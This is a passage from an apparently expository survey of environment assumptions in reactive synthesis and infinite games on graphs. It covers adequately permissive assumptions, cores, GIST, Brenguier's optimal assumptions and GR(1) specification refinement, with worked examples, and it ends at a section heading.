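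Nayak points out that the equivalence also gives ⟨⟨0⟩⟩_Ψ Φ = ⟨⟨0⟩⟩(Ψ ⇒ Φ) for these assumptions, so an ordinary solver for the implication computes the correct winning region. The equivalence also makes it safe to combine template assumptions with "or". If a strategy wins under each of two template assumptions, it also does so on the play meaning. It therefore wins under their disjunction on the play meaning, and so on the strategy meaning too.

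### An assumption as a set of strategies

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment assumption as any non-empty set of environment strategies, namely those that the system considers possible. If the set were empty, every system strategy would achieve every goal, because there would be no environment strategy to play against. An LTL formula stands for the set of environment strategies that guarantee it, so it counts as an assumption only if the environment has such a strategy. Like the rule of Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, this requirement excludes □◇(v1, v2) in the three-vertex game. Without it, interpreting the formula as a set of strategies would still let the system win vacuously.

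Their work comes from planning, where a program chooses actions for an agent such as a robot. The program uses a model called a planning domain, which lists the actions available in each state and the possible outcomes of each action. The environment cannot guarantee that every step of a play is an available action followed by one of its outcomes, because it cannot stop the agent from trying an unavailable action. The formula that Aminof and colleagues use therefore requires the environment to respond with a possible outcome only until the agent first tries an unavailable action. They also consider the fairness assumption that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome follows infinitely often. The environment can guarantee this by going through the outcomes in turn.

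A system strategy may win under one meaning but not the other. However, Aminof and colleagues prove that if the environment can guarantee the assumption, a winning strategy exists under one meaning exactly when one exists under the other. The proof uses determinacy, which means that if the system cannot guarantee a goal, the environment can guarantee that the goal fails. Suppose the system has no strategy that guarantees Ψ ⇒ Φ. Then the environment has a strategy under which Ψ holds and Φ fails on every play. This strategy guarantees Ψ, so it belongs to the assumption, and it defeats every system strategy. The system therefore has no winning strategy under the strategy meaning either.

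A designer who needs just one controller can therefore keep using a solver for the implication. For LTL formulas the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTL synthesis, so any algorithm takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formulas in the worst case. Checking whether the environment can guarantee a given formula is equally hard. But the implication rules out some good strategies. *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2019) calls a system that plans for the implication "too pessimistic", because it prepares for environments that only happen to satisfy the assumption without guaranteeing it. In the a-b-c game under Ψ1, the solver would reject the strategy of always taking e1, although that strategy works against every compliant opponent.

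### When the system cannot see every move

The agreement about whether a strategy exists depends on both players seeing everything. *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that amounts to a guessing game. The environment picks heads or tails, and the system then tries to match that pick without seeing it. The assumption is that the environment picks heads or the two picks differ.

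Since the environment picks first, it can guarantee the assumption only by picking heads. Under the strategy meaning, the system wins by picking heads too. Under the play meaning, the system has no winning strategy. Whichever side it plans to pick, the environment may pick the other, and then the assumption holds but the goal fails. The environment cannot guarantee a mismatch either, so the game is not determined.

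Aminof and colleagues also identify exactly when the same strategies win under both meanings for every goal. They define the core of an assumption as the set of plays that can arise from environment strategies that guarantee it. A strategy wins under an assumption on the strategy meaning exactly when it wins under the assumption's core on the play meaning. The two meanings therefore coincide if the core contains every play of the assumption, which the fallback construction proves for templates.

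A play belongs to the core if it satisfies the assumption and if, after each of its finite prefixes, the environment can still guarantee the assumption. In the a-b-c game, the core of Ψ1 contains only the plays that never cross e0. The play that repeats a, b, c forever is not in the core because Player 1 can no longer guarantee Ψ1 once the token moves from a to b. We can therefore compute the core by taking an automaton for the assumption, finding the states from which the environment cannot guarantee acceptance, and redirecting every path into them to a state that always rejects.

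### One agent and several peers

The core also makes it possible to handle an environment of several agents. In *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* (2025), Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues study such a system from the position of one agent, the protagonist, which shares a world with N peers. In each round all the agents move at once, the world responds, and every agent sees the result.

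The protagonist assumes that the world follows some strategy that guarantees an LTL specification φ_env, and that each peer i follows some strategy that guarantees an LTL specification φ_i in any such world, whatever the other agents do. There may be infinitely many such strategies, and the protagonist does not know which ones its peers have chosen. The problem is to find a strategy that achieves the protagonist's goal φ_0 against every combination of these strategies, or to determine that none exists.

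The method has three steps. The first translates these assumptions about strategies into a condition on plays. Let C_env be the core of φ_env for the world, and let C_i be the core of "C_env implies φ_i" for peer i. The protagonist's strategy solves the problem exactly if it guarantees

(C_env ∧ C_1 ∧ … ∧ C_N) ⇒ φ_0.

This is again an implication, but its left side now allows only plays that the assumed strategies can produce. It excludes any play on which a peer meets its specification only because the other agents happened to help. The formula no longer records which combination of strategies produced each play, but Aminof and colleagues prove that the protagonist does not need this information.

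In the second step, the algorithm builds an automaton for the whole condition by translating each LTL formula into an automaton, applying the state redirection wherever the condition requires a core, and combining the results. In the third step, it solves an ordinary two-player game on this automaton, in which the protagonist plays against all the peers and the world together.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it is no harder in the worst case than LTL synthesis without peers. Translating the formulas into automata already takes doubly exponential time. Combining the automata multiplies their numbers of states, but the product is still at most doubly exponential in the size of the input, and forming a core adds at most one state. The problem is 2EXPTIME-hard even without peers, when the only assumption is about the world. General distributed synthesis is undecidable, but this problem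 is decidable because the algorithm constructs only one controller, for an agent that sees everything.

The drawback is that each peer must be able to meet its specification without relying on any other agent. The robot and the person who build a diagonal out of blocks do not meet this requirement, because each can stop the other from finishing, so the set of strategies ascribed to the person would be empty.

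Aminof and colleagues suggest adding further layers. The first layer would contain the strategies with which the protagonist achieves its goal against unconstrained peers, and the second would contain the strategies with which the peers meet their specifications against such a protagonist. We could then compute a better strategy for the protagonist against those peers. This works for any number of layers as long as the assumptions are not circular. It would not help with the blocks, because the first layer would already be empty. If every agent makes an assumption about every other and all of them need strategies, Aminof and colleagues consider game-theoretic equilibria more appropriate.

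## Three conditions on an assumption: sufficient, implementable, permissive

Some assumptions, such as "true", do not help Player 0, and others, such as "false", let every strategy of Player 0 win. Anand and colleagues propose three conditions that a useful assumption should meet. Let Φ be Player 0's goal, Ψ an assumption on Player 1, and V the set of all vertices.

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
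|---|---|---|
| sufficient | ⟨⟨0⟩⟩_Ψ Φ ⊇ ⟨⟨0,1⟩⟩Φ | Player 0 can win under Ψ from every vertex from which the two players could reach Φ together |
| implementable | ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Ψ = V | Player 1 can guarantee Ψ from every vertex, whatever Player 0 does |
| permissive | Φ ⊆ Ψ | every play that satisfies Φ also satisfies Ψ |

An assumption that meets all three conditions is an adequately permissive assumption, or APA. Earlier methods for computing assumptions aimed at the first two, and Anand and colleagues added the third. They prove that every parity game has an APA, so every ω-regular goal has one too, though it may require a larger graph.

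### What the first two conditions achieve

An assumption Ψ is sufficient if ⟨⟨0⟩⟩_Ψ Φ, the region that Player 0 wins under Ψ, includes every vertex from which the goal Φ is possible. These vertices form the cooperative region. If the goal is impossible from every vertex, the cooperative region is empty and every assumption is sufficient, even "true".

No assumption that Player 1 can keep allows Player 0 to win from anywhere else. Suppose that Ψ is implementable and that Player 0 can win under Ψ from a vertex v. Player 1 has a compliant strategy. If Player 1 uses it against Player 0's winning strategy, the resulting play from v satisfies Φ, so v belongs to the cooperative region. This shows that ⟨⟨0⟩⟩_Ψ Φ ⊆ ⟨⟨0,1⟩⟩Φ. Sufficiency is the opposite inclusion, so an assumption that is both sufficient and implementable gives

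⟨⟨0⟩⟩_Ψ Φ = ⟨⟨0,1⟩⟩Φ.

Without implementability, the region won under Ψ may be too large. Suppose Player 0's goal in the three-vertex game is never to visit v2. A play that starts at v2 already violates this goal, so the cooperative region contains only v0 and v1. But under the assumption "false", Player 0 also counts as winning from v2.

A very strong or very weak assumption can easily meet some of the conditions. A sufficient assumption remains sufficient when we strengthen it, because Player 0's winning strategies still win. But the stronger assumption may exclude winning plays, or Player 1 may no longer be able to satisfy it. When we weaken an assumption, it remains implementable or permissive if it was before, but Player 0 may no longer be able to win.

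Nayak extends the definition to more than two players. An assumption Ψ_p on Player p is sufficient for a goal Φ if all the other players can together achieve Φ under Ψ_p from every vertex of the cooperative region. It is implementable if Player p alone can guarantee Ψ_p, and permissive if every play that satisfies Φ also satisfies Ψ_p. Merging the other players into one gives the two-player definition.

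### No two conditions imply the third

In the three-vertex game, Player 1 can keep the token at v0 and Player 0 can keep it at v1. Player 0 again wants the token to visit v2 infinitely often. The cooperative region for this goal is the whole graph, so an assumption is sufficient if Player 0 can win under it from all three vertices.

| Assumption | Formula | Sufficient | Implementable | Permissive |
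|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | no | yes | yes |
| the goal itself | □◇{v2} | yes | no | yes |
| Player 1 never waits at v0 | □¬(v0, v0) | yes | yes | no |
| if v0 recurs, the edge to v1 recurs | □◇{v0} ⇒ □◇(v0, v1) | yes | yes | yes |
| false | false | yes | no | no |

Under "true", Player 1 may wait at v0 forever, so Player 0 cannot win from any vertex.

A goal used as its own assumption is always permissive. But Player 0 can prevent visits to v2 by waiting at v1, so no Player 1 strategy complies with the assumption, and it is trivially sufficient. The assumption "False" is trivially sufficient for the same reason, and it also excludes every winning play.

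Under the assumption that Player 1 never waits at v0, Player 0 wins by always moving on. Player 1 can satisfy this assumption, but it excludes the play in which the token stays at v0 for one extra step and then goes round the graph forever. The weaker assumption ◇□¬(v0, v0), which lets Player 1 wait finitely often, is still not permissive. It excludes the play in which Player 1 waits one step longer on each visit to v0, even though the token keeps reaching v2.

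The conditional assumption in the fourth row excludes only plays in which the token eventually stays at v0 forever. No such play meets the goal, so the assumption is permissive. It is also implementable, as shown earlier, and sufficient, because Player 0 wins under it by always moving on.

"True" is an APA whenever the adversarial and cooperative regions are equal, because Player 0 then needs no help. In an example from Anand and colleagues, Player 0 can keep returning to its target without help, and one of Player 1's edges also leads towards the target. Requiring Player 1 to take this edge infinitely often whenever it has infinitely many chances would not help Player 0 win, and it would exclude winning plays that reach the target by another route.

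Researchers sometimes give up sufficiency on purpose. Nayak describes an algorithm that computes an APA and then drops every requirement to take certain edges infinitely often, because these requirements make later steps harder. The remaining assumption is implementable and permissive, but it may no longer be sufficient. In the three-vertex game, dropping the requirement to move on from v0 would leave only the assumption "true".

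Implementability prevents Player 0 from winning by breaking the assumption, but if the goal is itself an implication, Player 0 may still win by making its premise false. Suppose Player 0's goal is "if the token visits v2 infinitely often, then Player 1 waits at v0 infinitely often". Player 0 can satisfy it by waiting at v1 forever, so "true" is an APA for this goal even though Player 0 satisfies the goal vacuously.

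Nayak encounters this problem when players revise their assumptions over several rounds, and therefore computes the next assumption on Player p for a goal that requires both the other players' assumptions and Φ_p to hold. If the goal were instead "if the other players keep their assumptions, then Φ_p", sufficiency would be meaningless, because the other players could together reach it by breaking their own assumptions.

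### When Player 1 has its own goal

If Player 1 has no goal of its own, it may not matter much that an assumption excludes some winning plays, because the first two conditions already ensure that Player 0 can win wherever its goal is possible. But if Player 1 does have a goal, it must pursue it while keeping the assumption.

Anand and colleagues illustrate this with a small game, whose vertices we rename x, y and z. Player 1 owns y and may wait there, move the token to x, or move it to z. Player 0 owns z and may wait there or move the token to y. The only edge from x leads to y. Player 0 wants the token to eventually stay in {y, z}, and Player 1 wants it to eventually stay at y. Both players achieve their goals if the token eventually stays at y.

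Consider two possible assumptions on Player 1 that would help Player 0:

- Ψ_1 says that Player 1 takes the edge from y to x only finitely often, ◇□¬(y, x).
- Ψ_1′ says that if the token is at y infinitely often, Player 1 takes the edge from y to z infinitely often, □◇{y} ⇒ □◇(y, z).

Both assumptions are sufficient and implementable. Under Ψ_1, the token eventually stops visiting x, so Player 0 wins however it plays. Under Ψ_1′, Player 0 can win by keeping the token at z forever once it arrives. The token must reach z, because otherwise it would visit y infinitely often, and Ψ_1′ would then require Player 1 to move it to z. Player 1 can satisfy Ψ_1 by never moving to x, and Ψ_1′ by always moving to z.

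However, Ψ_1′ is not permissive, because it excludes the play in which the token stays at y forever. Moreover, no play satisfies both Ψ_1′ and Player 1's own goal, because a token that eventually stays at y is at y infinitely often but takes the edge to z only finitely often.

Ψ_1 is permissive and does not cause this conflict. Player 1 can wait at y, which satisfies Ψ_1 and serves its own goal. Player 1 also needs an assumption on Player 0, who could otherwise keep the token at z forever. A suitable assumption, Ψ_0, is that Player 0 waits at z only finitely often. If Player 1 always waits at y and Player 0 always moves from z to y, the token settles at y from any starting vertex. Both players then reach their goals and satisfy the assumptions on them.

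For Player 0's goal, an earlier tool called GIST computes the unhelpful assumption Ψ_1′. GIST implements the method of Chatterjee and colleagues, whose assumptions can forbid an edge or require Player 1 to take it infinitely often if Player 1 has infinitely many chances to do so. They cannot limit Player 1 to taking an edge only finitely often, so the method cannot express Ψ_1.

More generally, suppose that Ψ_1 is permissive for Player 0's goal Φ_0 and that Ψ_0 is permissive for Player 1's goal Φ_1. Any play that satisfies both goals then satisfies both assumptions, because Φ_0 implies Ψ_1 and Φ_1 implies Ψ_0. Together, the assumptions therefore exclude no joint solution.

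Permissiveness is the weakest condition that keeps every joint solution for every possible goal of Player 1. Suppose an assumption on Player 1 excludes a play ρ that satisfies Φ_0. If ρ is the only play that satisfies Φ_1, the players can reach both goals only if Player 1 breaks the assumption. Designers often do not know Player 1's goal in distributed synthesis, where they compute assumptions before they have settled on a controller for every component.

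### What permissiveness does not guarantee

A permissive assumption keeps all of Player 0's winning plays, but Player 1 may still be unable to reach its own goal. If no play meets both players' goals, no assumption can let both players win.

A conflict may arise even if the two goals are compatible. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) describes a game in which Player 0 wants the token to visit vertex c infinitely often and Player 1 wants it to visit vertex d only finitely often. Player 0 owns a and can move the token from there to b or straight to c. Player 1 owns b and can keep the token there or move it to d, which is on the only route from b to c. The APA on Player 1 requires it to move the token to d infinitely often if the token is at b infinitely often, which conflicts with Player 1's goal.

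Player 1 can achieve its own goal by waiting at b or keep the assumption by moving to d, but it cannot guarantee both. If the token keeps returning to b, the assumption requires infinitely many moves to d and the goal allows only finitely many. Both players can still succeed if Player 0 eventually stops sending the token to b, which Player 1 cannot force. A permissive assumption allows the plays in which Player 0 stops.

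Anand, Nayak and Schmuck therefore add a separate requirement, which they call compatibility. Each player must have a strategy that follows both its own strategy template (a set of rules for reaching its goal) and the assumption the other player makes about it. If no such strategy exists, the players must revise their assumptions.

Another limitation arises because permissiveness is a condition on plays, whereas Player 1 has to choose a strategy. In the three-vertex game, consider the assumption

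□¬(v0, v0) ∨ □◇{v2},

which says that Player 1 never waits at v0 or that the token visits v2 infinitely often. This is an APA. It allows every play that meets the goal, Player 1 can guarantee it by never waiting, and Player 0 wins under it by always moving on.

But if Player 1 waits at v0 once, it must then guarantee infinitely many visits to v2 to keep the assumption, and Player 0 can prevent these by waiting at v1. Player 1's only compliant strategies are therefore those that never wait at v0, exactly as under the assumption "Player 1 never waits at v0", which is not permissive.

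The same construction works for any assumption Ψ that is sufficient and implementable, since "Ψ or Φ" is always an APA. The additional plays may be useless to Player 1. Suppose Player 1's goal is to wait at v0 infinitely often and have the token visit v2 infinitely often. The players can achieve this together, but Player 1 cannot pursue it while complying with the assumption above. Under the conditional assumption from the table, Player 1 can wait one step on each visit to v0 and then move on.

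Templates avoid this problem. The fallback construction in the previous section shows that if Player 1 can guarantee a template assumption from every vertex, then for each play that satisfies the assumption, Player 1 has a compliant strategy that can produce it. So if such an assumption is permissive, a compliant Player 1 can still follow any of Player 0's winning plays.

### One assumption for every starting vertex

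Sufficiency requires a single assumption to work from every vertex of the cooperative region. GIST, in its original form, computes an assumption for one chosen starting vertex. An assumption that covers the whole region is more convenient if the designers do not know where the system will start, or if a fault may move it to an unexpected state, because they do not have to compute a new one.

The drawback is that the assumption may restrict Player 1 when Player 0 needs no help. Suppose Player 0 wants the token to eventually stay at v1 in the three-vertex game. If the token starts at v1, Player 0 can win alone by staying there, so the assumption "true" would be enough for that starting vertex. From v0 or v2, Player 0 needs Player 1 to move the token to v1. The conditional assumption □◇{v0} ⇒ □◇(v0, v1) is an APA for this goal too, but it forbids Player 1 from staying at v0 forever even in plays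 that start at v1.

Permissiveness limits how much an assumption restricts Player 1. If Player 0 has a strategy that wins from some vertex without help, every play from there that follows the strategy satisfies Φ and therefore satisfies any permissive assumption. Player 1 may then move freely as long as Player 0 uses that strategy. In the example, the assumption restricts Player 1 only if Player 0 gives up its unaided win by moving the token away from v1.

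Requiring a single assumption does not rule anything out in principle, because the assumption could contain a separate clause for each starting vertex. But templates do not refer to the starting vertex, so a designer who wants simple rules about edges must accept the same rules for all plays.

### Different assumptions for the same goal

A goal may have many APAs, and they may divide freedom between the players in different ways. With Player 0's original goal in the three-vertex game, we can weaken the conditional assumption by adding an exception for plays in which Player 0 has waited at v1 at some point:

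(□◇{v0} ⇒ □◇(v0, v1)) ∨ ◇(v1, v1).

The weakened assumption is still an APA. Weakening cannot make it less implementable or less permissive, and Player 0 can still win by always moving on, because the exception then never applies. Player 1 has more freedom, since it may now stay at v0 forever once Player 0 has waited at v1. This restricts Player 0, which could wait at v1 for a few steps on each visit and still win under the original conditional assumption, but may now lose after a single wait.

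The definition of an APA does not rank these assumptions. It requires an assumption to allow every winning play but does not limit how many losing plays the assumption excludes. As the weaker version shows, the original conditional assumption unnecessarily excludes plays in which Player 0 waits at v1 and Player 1 later stays at v0 forever.

Chatterjee and colleagues wanted assumptions to be as weak as possible, but found that some specifications have no unique weakest assumption and that for others it is NP-hard to compute one. Anand and colleagues do not require the weakest assumption, so they can compute an APA in polynomial time from a cooperative game, which is easier to solve. The resulting assumption may restrict Player 1 more than necessary.

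## Smallest and weakest assumptions

Other researchers aim for the smallest or the weakest assumption. Some look for the assumption with the fewest restrictions on Player 1's edges. Others compare assumptions as sets of plays and look for one they cannot weaken further. Both usually consider a single starting vertex, so "sufficient" here means that Player 0 can win from that vertex under the assumption.

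### Why "as weak as possible" is hard to define

Chatterjee and colleagues ran into the problem while specifying hardware. In a simplified version, the environment controls the signals "request" and "cancel", and the system controls "grant". The system must eventually send a grant after each request, but it may not send one in the step after a cancel or another grant. The environment can prevent all grants by sending "cancel" forever.

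The assumption that the environment never cancels is sufficient, but a system built on it could ignore the cancel signal altogether. Assuming that "cancel" is off infinitely often is also sufficient and is weaker, but it restricts the environment even when there are no requests. A still weaker assumption is that each request is eventually followed by a step with no cancel or with a grant.

This weakening may not lead to a single weakest assumption. Suppose the system must either keep its output on until signal A arrives or keep it off until signal B arrives. Assuming that A eventually arrives is sufficient, and so is assuming that B does. A weakest assumption would have to allow every play that either of these allows. But if the assumption guarantees only that A or B will arrive, the system has no reliable way to choose between keeping its output on and keeping it off.

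A weaker assumption may also restrict the system more. In the previous section, the exception for plays in which Player 0 has waited at v1 had this effect. Chatterjee and colleagues want to avoid this extra restriction where possible.

### The fewest edges

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore restrict Player 1's edges in the game graph in two steps. The first step forbids every edge that lets Player 1 leave the cooperative region. No winning play uses such an edge, because the goal is impossible once the token is outside. If Player 1 avoids these edges, Player 0 can keep the token inside the region. This step takes polynomial time.

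Staying inside the region may not be enough to reach the goal, so the second step makes some of Player 1's remaining edges live. Player 1 must take a live edge infinitely often if the token is at the edge's source infinitely often. In the three-vertex game, the first step forbids nothing, and the second makes the edge from v0 to v1 live, which gives the assumption □◇{v0} ⇒ □◇(v0, v1).

Finding the smallest sufficient set of live edges is NP-hard, even for Büchi goals. The proof translates 3SAT formulas into games. A 3SAT formula is a set of clauses, each containing three literals (variables or negated variables). The 3SAT problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause contains a true literal.

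In the game, Player 1 owns a vertex for each literal, where it can move the token to the target or avoid it. Player 0 owns a vertex for each variable, where it chooses the variable or its negation, and a vertex for each clause, where it chooses one of its three literals. Player 1 decides which of Player 0's vertices the token visits.

Suppose there are n variables and we allow only n live edges. Each variable needs a live edge to the target from at least one of its two literals, so each variable gets exactly one. Choosing these edges amounts to choosing which literals are true. Player 0 can then win from every clause vertex only if every clause contains a true literal. Player 1 reaches Player 0's vertices through a grid with so many routes that live edges inside the grid cannot replace those at the literals.

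Chatterjee and colleagues settle for a locally minimal set, which is a sufficient set that becomes insufficient if we remove any edge. They start by making all of Player 1's edges live and remove one edge at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient. The result may depend on the order of removal, and a smaller sufficient set may exist. But the number of tests is polynomial, because removing more edges cannot make an insufficient set sufficient.

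Each test adds chance moves to the original game. At the source of a live edge, a random draw selects either one of the vertex's live edges or a copy of the vertex, where Player 1 chooses among the other edges. If the token returns to the source infinitely often, the draw selects every live edge infinitely often with probability 1. Player 0 wins the new game with probability 1 exactly when the live edges are sufficient in the original game. The test takes quadratic time for Büchi and co-Büchi goals. For parity goals, it reduces to an ordinary parity game, so the polynomial-time algorithm reported in 2026 also applies.

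For some co-Büchi goals, no set of live edges is sufficient. Suppose Player 1 owns a vertex y, where it can stay or move to x, and the only edge from x leads back to y. Player 0 wants the token to eventually stay at y forever. Both vertices are in the cooperative region, so the first step forbids nothing. Making the self-loop at y live still allows Player 1 to visit x infinitely often, and making the edge to x live forces those visits.

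### The tool GIST

*GIST* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2010) describes a tool that carries out both steps. The tool uses other programs to translate an LTL formula into a parity automaton and to solve parity games, and it returns the assumption as an automaton.

In one example, the system must grant every request in the same step but must not grant in a step with a cancel. GIST forbids the edges on which "request" and "cancel" occur together. It drops this restriction if the system has already left a request unanswered, because the goal has already failed. In another example, the system must grant infinitely often but never during a cancel. One live edge is enough, and it gives the assumption that "cancel" is off infinitely often if the system never grants during a cancel.

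On random games in which chance controlled a tenth of the vertices, GIST took about 1.2 seconds on average for 1,000 vertices and about 42 minutes for 50,000. Searching for live edges may involve solving many such games. In synthesis, however, translating the LTL formula into an automaton takes the most computation.

### Assumptions that no weaker one can replace

*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) compares assumptions only as sets of plays. An assumption is optimal within a class if it is sufficient and no strictly weaker assumption in that class is sufficient. Unlike the number of edges, this criterion does not depend on which graph represents the goal. In a game Brenguier takes from the 2008 paper, forbidding either of two edges is sufficient. Forbidding the first edge is the stronger assumption because it also makes the second unreachable, although each assumption forbids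 only one edge.

To find an optimal assumption, we can start from a strategy of Player 0. The weakest assumption under which a given strategy wins excludes only the losing plays that the strategy can produce. Whether this assumption is optimal depends on the strategy. Brenguier matches three classes of assumptions with three classes of strategies:

| Class of assumption | What it may restrict | Strategies that give the optimal assumptions |
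|---|---|---|
| general | any plays | strongly winning: if a history of the strategy makes it possible to guarantee the goal, the strategy guarantees it from there |
| ensurable | only plays that Player 1 can avoid: after any history the assumption allows, Player 1 can still guarantee it | admissible: no other strategy beats all the Player 1 strategies that this one beats, and at least one more |
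| input | only the sequence of inputs, whatever the outputs | remorse-free admissible: no other strategy wins on all the input sequences on which this one wins, and at least one more |

A strategy is *remorse-free* if it wins on every input sequence on which any strategy wins. Such a strategy does not always exist, but when one does, there is only one optimal input assumption.

Suppose the environment sends pings, and the system must answer each with "ack" until the environment sends a stop signal, which the system must answer with "bye". After that, anything is allowed. The system cannot guarantee this goal, because the environment may never send the stop signal.

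The strategy of always answering "bye" wins if the first signal is "stop" and loses immediately if it is a ping. It is still strongly winning, because no strategy can guarantee the goal after a ping. The corresponding optimal assumption is that if the first signal is a ping, the system does not always answer "bye". The system can win vacuously by breaking this assumption itself.

This strategy is not admissible, because answering pings with "ack" and the stop signal with "bye" is at least as good against every environment and better against those that send some pings first. The optimal ensurable assumption for this better strategy is that the stop signal eventually arrives unless the system answers a ping wrongly. The optimal input assumption is that the stop signal eventually arrives. Brenguier recommends input assumptions for environments that cannot react, such as a file of inputs stored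 on disk.

There may be infinitely many optimal assumptions. Suppose the system must raise a flag for the first time exactly one step before a signal. Assuming that the signal comes at step 5 is sufficient, and so is assuming that it comes at step 6, or at any particular later step. None of these input assumptions is weaker than another, and each is optimal. A user can narrow the choice by giving Brenguier's algorithm a scenario, a set of plays that the finished system must be able to produce.

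The algorithm computes an optimal ensurable assumption from a parity automaton in exponential time, or in polynomial time given a fast solver for parity games. A second algorithm starts from a sufficient assumption that the designer supplies and generalises it, in exponential time, to an optimal ensurable assumption that allows at least the same plays.

Brenguier's example is a sender that repeats each packet until the receiver acknowledges it. If a designer assumes that the network never loses two packets in a row, the sender has no guarantee during a longer disruption. The generalised assumption requires only that some packets keep getting through.

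Optimal ensurable assumptions are also permissive. Suppose such an assumption excluded a winning play. Then the admissible strategy it is based on would at some point give up a position from which the players could still reach the goal together. A strategy that followed the winning play from that position would do at least as well in every case and better in one, so the first strategy would not be admissible. Optimal input assumptions, however, need not be permissive. For example, the assumption "the signal comes at step 5" excludes plays in which the system correctly predicts a signal at step 6.

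### A disputed uniqueness theorem

Chatterjee and colleagues state that for each starting vertex in the cooperative region there is a unique smallest set of forbidden edges that lets Player 0 stay in the region without excluding any play that stays there. Brenguier gives a counterexample. The system outputs 1 or 2, and the play succeeds if the environment answers with the same number. Forbidding the wrong answer to 1 is sufficient, because the system can then output 1, and forbidding the wrong answer to 2 is sufficient for the same reason. Each set contains one edge and excludes no successful play, so the smallest set is not unique.

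*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018), in its longer version, says that the claim of a unique smallest set is wrong. The published version says only that uniqueness fails for Brenguier's notion of ensurable assumptions. The example refutes the claim for a single starting vertex, but it does not affect the 2008 algorithm, which computes one set for the whole cooperative region. If the game may also start just after the system has output 1 or 2, we have to forbid both wrong answers, and the smallest set is unique again.

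### Repairing GR(1) specifications

An automaton can be hard to read even if it comes from a small set of edges. Chatterjee and colleagues could not express their computed assumption for the request-and-cancel example in LTL. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), Alur, Moarref and Topcu therefore look for short formulas that fit the GR(1) format.

Their method starts from a counter-strategy, a strategy with which the environment defeats every possible system. It finds patterns that hold on all plays of the counter-strategy, such as "the environment eventually keeps this signal on forever". The negation of any such pattern is an assumption that excludes the counter-strategy. The method adds one of these assumptions and checks whether the specification is now realizable. If not, it computes a new counter-strategy and repeats the process, up to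 a depth that the user sets. It discards assumptions that contradict the specification's existing ones.

The user chooses which signals the formulas may mention. Fewer signals give simpler formulas but often stronger assumptions. In one example, the method can exclude a counter-strategy with "clear is never on" or with the weaker but longer "clear is never on without a request". The first makes the specification realizable, but it bans a signal the designers presumably wanted to use.

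Adding assumptions one at a time may leave some that are no longer necessary. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, call an assumption redundant if the others already exclude every counter-strategy found so far. Their algorithm records which assumptions exclude which counter-strategies. Whenever it adds an assumption, it checks the new one against the old counter-strategies and removes any assumption that has become redundant. The resulting set is minimal in that each assumption is needed to exclude some known counter-strategy, but it may not be the smallest or weakest set possible.

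Cavezza and colleagues ran three versions of the search for 24 hours each on six specifications. Three describe a bus that connects parts of a chip, with 2, 4 or 8 components competing for access, and three describe robots. The hybrid version keeps both the reduced and the unreduced sets. The table gives the number of solutions and, in brackets, the most common number of assumptions in a solution.

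| Specification | Without removal | With removal | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| bus, 2 components | 84 (4) | 59 (2) | 229 (2) |
| bus, 4 components | 48 (4) | 24 (3) | 93 (4) |
| bus, 8 components | 10 (4) | 0 | 3 (4) |
| colour-sorting robot | 28 (5) | 22 (1) | 59 (6) |
| self-balancing robot | 896 (3) | 483 (2) | 680 (2) |
| humanoid robot | 150 (3) | 36 (1) | 164 (2) |

Removing redundant assumptions gave shorter solutions but fewer of them, and none for the largest bus. Smaller sets of assumptions restrict the environment less, so the search may need more steps to make the specification realizable. The hybrid search found solutions for the largest bus, including one whose assumptions all appear in each of the ten original solutions.

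### Three measures on one game

To compare the measures, we add an edge to the three-vertex game so that Player 1 can also move the token from v0 straight to v2. Player 0 still wants the token to visit v2 infinitely often, and the token starts at v0.

One live edge is sufficient. It can be the edge to v1 or the new edge to v2, and the removal procedure may return either. If it returns the edge to v1, the assumption is not permissive, because it excludes the winning play that alternates between v0 and v2.

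A permissive alternative puts both edges in a live group, which means that if the token is at v0 infinitely often, Player 1 must leave v0 infinitely often, by either edge. This game has a permissive assumption made of live groups but none made of live edges, as Nayak notes is true of some Büchi games.

For the strategy of always moving on from v1, Brenguier's optimal ensurable assumption is even weaker. It is satisfied if the live group condition holds or if Player 0 waits at v1 at some point, which is the exception from the previous section. The table shows which plays each assumption allows.

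| Play from v0 | Goal | Live edge to v1 | Live group | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeats v0, v1, v2 | met | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| repeats v0, v2 | met | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| Player 0 waits once at v1 and moves on, then Player 1 stays at v0 forever | missed | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| Player 1 stays at v0 forever from the start | missed | excluded | excluded | excluded |

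The optimal assumption is optimal for only one plan of Player 0. If Player 0 plans to wait one step on its first visit to v1, the optimal assumption is different, and if it plans to wait two steps, it is different again. The live group works for all these plans, so it is more useful if the designers have not yet chosen Player 0's strategy. The single live edge is a problem if Player 1 has its own reasons to avoid v1.

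### When a short assumption is better

A person often has to decide whether the real environment will satisfy the assumption. Cavezza and colleagues want concise assumptions for this reason, and Alur and colleagues let the user limit the size of the formulas. Having fewer assumptions also speeds up the search, because the time needed to compute a counter-strategy grows in proportion to their number.

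A small assumption may also suit a supplier building Player 1. "Keep moving the token to v1" is easy to understand and test, and the supplier does not need to know what Player 0 is planning. If the supplier's component has no other goal, it loses nothing by never using the direct edge to v2. The optimal assumption would require the supplier to check whether Player 0 has ever waited at v1, and the only benefit would be that the component could stop cooperating after that.

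A weaker assumption is worth the extra complexity if nobody can build the environment to satisfy a stronger one. The sender cannot stop a network from losing packets in bursts, so it is better off with an assumption that still holds when this happens.

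## Computing assumptions when the goal is to avoid, revisit or stay in a region

An adequately permissive assumption (APA) is easier to compute than the smallest or the weakest one. If Player 0 wants to avoid a region, keep revisiting it or eventually stay in it, an algorithm can find an APA in time proportional to the size of the game graph. The algorithm first computes the cooperative winning region and then places conditions on some of Player 1's edges.

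### Unsafe edges, co-live edges and live groups

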